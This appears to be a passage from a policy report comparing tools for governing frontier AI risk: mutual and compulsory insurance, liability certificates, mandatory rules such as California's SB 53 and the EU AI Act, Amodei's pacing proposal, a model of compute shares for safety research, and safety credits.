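A mutual insurer is owned by its policyholders. The oldest in the United States, the Philadelphia Contributionship, has insured buildings against fire since 1752. Dattani proposes a mutual for frontier AI developers. It would enforce safety standards, have members review one another's incidents, and pool money for safety research.

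In a simple version, five developers might each put $200 million into a fund. If a court ordered one of them to pay $400 million, the fund would pay, and each of the five would contribute $80 million to refill it. Every member would therefore have a financial reason to monitor the others. Friedman suggests that such mutuals could charge riskier members more and offer more cover to those that adopted extra safeguards. Many large American law firms already insure themselves this way, although they compete for the same clients.

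A mutual's great advantage is that its members understand the technology. But they also compete with one another, so Birch may not want Alder's engineers to review its incidents. Members could also agree on standards that suited all of them but left the public exposed, because a catastrophe would cost far more than the fund held. The pooled research money is the most promising part, because it would pay for work that no company wants to fund alone.

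### How to price a loss that has never happened

Insurers usually set premiums from records of past losses, and there are no records of AI catastrophes. But Weil points out that insurers covered satellites before any had been lost, and that American insurers formed pools to cover nuclear reactors in 1957, before one had melted down. Insurers need only a price at which they are willing to provide cover, and they charge more when they know less about the risk.

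Suppose a policy would pay $1 billion after a serious accident, and the insurer thinks the yearly chance of one is between 0.1% and 2%. The expected yearly payment is then between $1 million and $20 million, and a cautious insurer might charge $25 million a year. If the developer lets outside experts examine its systems, and they narrow the range to between 0.1% and 0.5%, the same insurer might charge $7 million. The developer would save $18 million a year because the insurer could estimate its risk more precisely.

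The insurer could start with what it can observe, such as the compute behind a model, its test results and how widely customers use it. It could also consider hypothetical disasters. The US government has for years required insurers to price hypothetical terrorist attacks, and Carpenter (2026) argues in *We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster* that it should require the same for the most severe AI risks.

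Weil would make this cover compulsory for AI developers, as it is for nearly all American car owners. Each policy would cover the whole company for a year, and the insurer would reassess the risk if the company began a new frontier training run or released a model for anyone to download. Compulsory cover matters because a company that could never pay for a disaster has little reason to insure against one. It would work only on top of liability. Weil and Arnold (2025) point out in *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group* that insurance alone won't make companies bear the costs they impose on others.

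An insurer would have a better reason to be accurate than the verifier Alder hires, because it loses money if it calls a dangerous company safe. Underwriters Laboratories, whose safety mark appears on billions of products, began in 1894 with the backing of fire insurers. But this incentive weakens for the largest catastrophes, because an insurer, like a developer, can't lose more than it can pay. An insurer that can pay at most $10 billion loses the same amount whether a disaster costs $100 billion or $16 trillion. Weil accepts this, and would leave the rarest and worst risks to public oversight, shared liability and government money.

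Munich Re has insured the performance of AI models since 2018, and some policies now cover losses from chatbots' mistakes. But Trout (2026), in *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance*, reports that some major insurers have begun to exclude AI risks, leaving gaps for specialists and start-ups. Allen (2026), in *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, wants the government to help the AI insurance market grow, mainly so that more businesses will use AI.

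### A certificate in place of a lawsuit

Some proposals would give AI developers some protection from lawsuits if they meet the standards of a licensed private verifier. Supporters expect verifiers to keep standards more current than a government agency could, and the legal protection would give companies a strong reason to join.

The certificate can discourage better safety work. Suppose it removes 90% of Birch's liability, and Birch's engineers then discover a safeguard that costs $5 million and would prevent $20 million in expected damages. Birch would buy the safeguard if it were fully liable, but with the certificate, Birch would save only $2 million in damages and so wouldn't buy it. Weil likewise argues that protection from lawsuits gives companies a reason to do whatever the certificate requires, instead of a reason to reduce risk by any sensible means.

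If developers also choose and pay their verifiers, they can shop for a lenient one, much as securities issuers shopped for favourable credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis. A product certified by mistake would be less safe than it appeared, and its victims would have trouble suing. As with an offset, a certificate of doubtful value would excuse a company from a real obligation.

Connecticut has begun a limited version of this bargain. A law passed in spring 2026 allows the state to approve up to five verifiers in a pilot scheme, and their certificates will help companies in court without protecting them completely. An earlier version of California's SB 813 would have gone further and shielded certified developers from liability. Under Weil's plan, the insurer would do the verifier's job and the developer would remain fully liable.

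### What the law already requires

Mandatory rules apply before anyone gets hurt, and could require minimum safeguards, outside tests, or both. For example, a rule might forbid a company to release a model if more than 2% of attempts to get chemical weapons advice succeed. On Gray Swan's test, GPT-6.2 Astra would have passed at 1.4% and Gemini 4 Neon would have failed at 5.7%. The regulator wouldn't need to know what Google had planned to do, and Google couldn't comply by paying OpenAI. Such a rule deals directly with the least safe models, which tradable credits can leave unchanged.

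Existing laws are mostly less demanding. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), in effect since January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks, publish a report with each new frontier model, and tell the state about serious safety incidents, usually within 15 days. It also protects employees who report dangers. The law doesn't set a minimum level of safety or require an outside audit, and the maximum fine is $1 million per violation. In *Trust but Verify*, Ziosi (2026) argues that how California implements the law will affect AI governance well beyond the state.

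New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, is due to take effect on 1 January 2027. It has similar publication requirements but gives companies only 72 hours to report an incident.

The European Union's AI Act goes further by requiring developers of the most capable general-purpose models to test them, including by trying to make them misbehave, and to assess and reduce serious risks. Developers must also protect the models from theft and report serious incidents. These duties have applied since August 2025, and the European Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later, with fines of up to 3% of a company's worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A voluntary code of practice calls for outside evaluation in many cases.

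These duties also limit what a safety credit could fairly reward. A developer that sells a frontier model in Europe must already test it for serious risks, so a registry shouldn't award credits for those tests.

The US Congress is considering the FRONTIER Act. According to ARI's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes*, it would require safety plans and independent checks, but it would also override state safeguards and give whistleblowers no way to report violations. The largest developers would have to hire licensed verifiers that report to federal officials. Weil thinks Congress could turn this into an insurance system with one amendment.

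### Amodei's plan

Anthropic has proposed rules of its own. In October 2026 it gave US lawmakers a draft bill on AI safety and security, as Ghaffary (2026), in *Anthropic Pitches AI Safety Bill to Lawmakers*, reported. The next month, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, outlined a law with five parts:

- developers would have to assess the risks of their models
- outsiders would test the models and audit the companies
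- evaluators would work inside each company with access like an employee's
- a speed limit would stop AI from improving itself without human guidance, with a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model could help build the next one
- the government could block training runs that it considered too risky

Amodei opposes a general pause, which he calls infeasible and undesirable. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reports that Anthropic has adopted a trial version of the speed limit, waiting 14 days before it uses a new frontier model for research on stronger ones. The company also delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to improve security and alignment. Unlike the FRONTIER Act, Amodei's proposed law would leave states free to set stricter rules in most areas.

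A waiting period is easier to check than a safety score, since an evaluator inside the company can see when researchers start using a new model. Someone would still have to decide what counts as "much stronger", and a developer could split one large improvement into several small ones. Deciding whether to block a training run would take more judgement, because officials would have to predict the dangers of a model that doesn't exist yet.

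The main political objection is regulatory capture, in which an industry shapes the rules for its own benefit. Axios's *AI leaders beg* (December 2026) reports that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's November plan regulatory capture. In October, Doescher's *Why Dario Amodei needs AI regulation for Anthropic to stay on top* (2026) had argued that Anthropic couldn't afford to lose its place in a market with few competitors unless its revenue kept growing extremely fast. Karpf's *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026) favours regulation but opposes letting the leading company decide the pace.

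The accusation has some merit. An audit that costs $50 million a year would take 0.1% of revenue at a company with $50 billion in sales, but 10% at a rival with $500 million. But lawmakers can exempt smaller companies, as California did. The speed limit also doesn't fit the accusation well, because if it covered only models that advance the frontier, as Anthropic's own 14-day wait does, it would slow the leader and let others catch up. Anthropic may well benefit from parts of the plan, but Congress can't judge from that whether the plan would make AI safer.

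### A minimum share of compute for safety

A law could also require developers to use a certain share of their compute for safety research. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) calculates what this might achieve during an 18-month period in which AI goes from automating programming to outperforming top human experts. At the start, one developer uses 50% of its compute to improve its models, 5% for safety research and 45% to serve customers.

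In the model, safety research builds up knowledge that reduces all later danger. The probability of catastrophe is

P = 1 − e^(−H)

where H is the danger added up over the whole period. Without a new rule, H is 1.39 and P is 75%. Gan then lets the regulator take compute from customers, as long as they lose no more than 11.5% of the services they would have received. If safety gets a constant share, the regulator can raise it from 5% to 14.8%, and the probability of catastrophe falls to 57.7%.

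Spending the compute early works better. Safety gets more than a third of all compute at first, and its share falls back to 5% once AI is halfway to its final level of ability, at around month 15. This lowers H to about 0.71 and the probability to 51%. Early research has longer to be useful, and customers lose less because the models are weaker and the developer has fewer chips. If the starting probability is 25% instead of 75%, the same approach lowers it to 14%. H falls by about half in both cases.

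These figures follow from Gan's assumptions and aren't forecasts. The 75% comes from a worked example by the AI Futures Project. Gan set the effectiveness of safety research so that a 12-month pause would cut the 75% to 40%, which assumes that safety research works well. Gan also assumes that the danger ends after the 18 months, that only one developer matters, and that the government can see how the developer uses every chip and force the developer to comply.

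The model is more useful for deciding where the compute should come from. Taking it from customers is cheaper if the developer can quickly switch its research chips to serving them once the research is finished. But if improving models takes up more than about 64% of compute, slowing that work is cheaper. According to Anthropic's accounts for the first half of 2026, at least 73% of its compute spending went to uses other than serving paying customers, though this includes free users and some safety work. On those figures, the extra compute should come from research on stronger models.

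A compute share needs a definition of safety research, though not a baseline. A developer that had to raise its share from 5% to 15% could relabel ordinary research as safety research and change nothing else. Some real safety research also makes models more capable, and Gan finds that this is the main thing a regulator would want to know about before committing to a fixed share. The best plan gives safety its largest share at the beginning, so a law passed late would lose some of the benefit.

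### How these tools compare with credits

The table compares these tools with a credit that lets its buyer skip safety work.

| Tool | What someone must measure | Easiest way to game it | Who pays | What happens if the measurement is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liability | Harm, and who caused it | Hide the evidence | The company at fault | Victims go unpaid, or the wrong company pays |
| Shared residual liability | Harm, and each rival's riskiness | Lobby for a favourable formula | All frontier developers | Some rivals pay too much |
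| Catastrophe bond | The trigger, and each developer's safeguards | Train for the index | Developers, then investors | Investors lose money, or victims get none |
| Compulsory or mutual insurance | Each developer's risk | Hide problems from the insurer | Developers, then the insurer | The insurer loses money, up to its limit |
| Minimum safeguards | Whether a model passes | Train for the test | Developers and their customers | Unsafe models pass, or safe ones arrive late |
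| Minimum compute share | Which chips do safety research | Relabel other research | Customers, or research on stronger models | Little changes |
| Credit used as an offset | Improvement over a baseline | Inflate the baseline | The buyer | The buyer skips real work and gets little in return |

None of these tools can measure the chance of a catastrophe. Liability and insurance work best for common harms, because estimates of those harms can eventually be checked against what happened. Minimum safeguards can help with catastrophic risks if there is a good test for a specific cause, such as advice on chemical weapons. If a compute share fails because companies relabel their research, the public is about as safe as before, whereas a failed offset leaves the public less safe.

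Political support is harder to compare. Ordinary liability already exists, and California, New York and the EU have passed some mandatory rules. Shared liability would make companies pay for their rivals' disasters, so they would probably fight it. Stronger national rules in the United States also face resistance. Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, describes a "chilly reception outside Anthropic" for Amodei's proposals, though Lotz notes that the balance of power in Washington will soon change and that calls for restrictions are growing.

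Credits can reward a company for doing more than the law requires and for helping competitors meet the requirements. If the law allowed at most 2% of chemical weapons requests to succeed, OpenAI would gain nothing from the rule by lowering its rate from 1.4% to 0.5%, or by publishing its method so that Google could pass too. Liability wouldn't reward OpenAI for helping Google either, because OpenAI doesn't pay for attacks that use Gemini. A credit could reward OpenAI for publishing the method.

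A voluntary registry could also start before Congress acts. If lawmakers want a mandate, allowing credits might win enough support for a stricter one. Suppose companies would accept a duty to do 10,000 hours of safety research each, or 15,000 hours if they could buy a third of them as credits. If only 16% of the credits were real, as in the carbon studies, each company would do 10,000 hours itself and its credits would represent 800 real hours elsewhere, for a total of 800 more than under the rule without credits. If companies could buy half the hours, the total would be 7,500 plus 1,200, or 8,700, which is less than the 10,000 hours they would do without credits.
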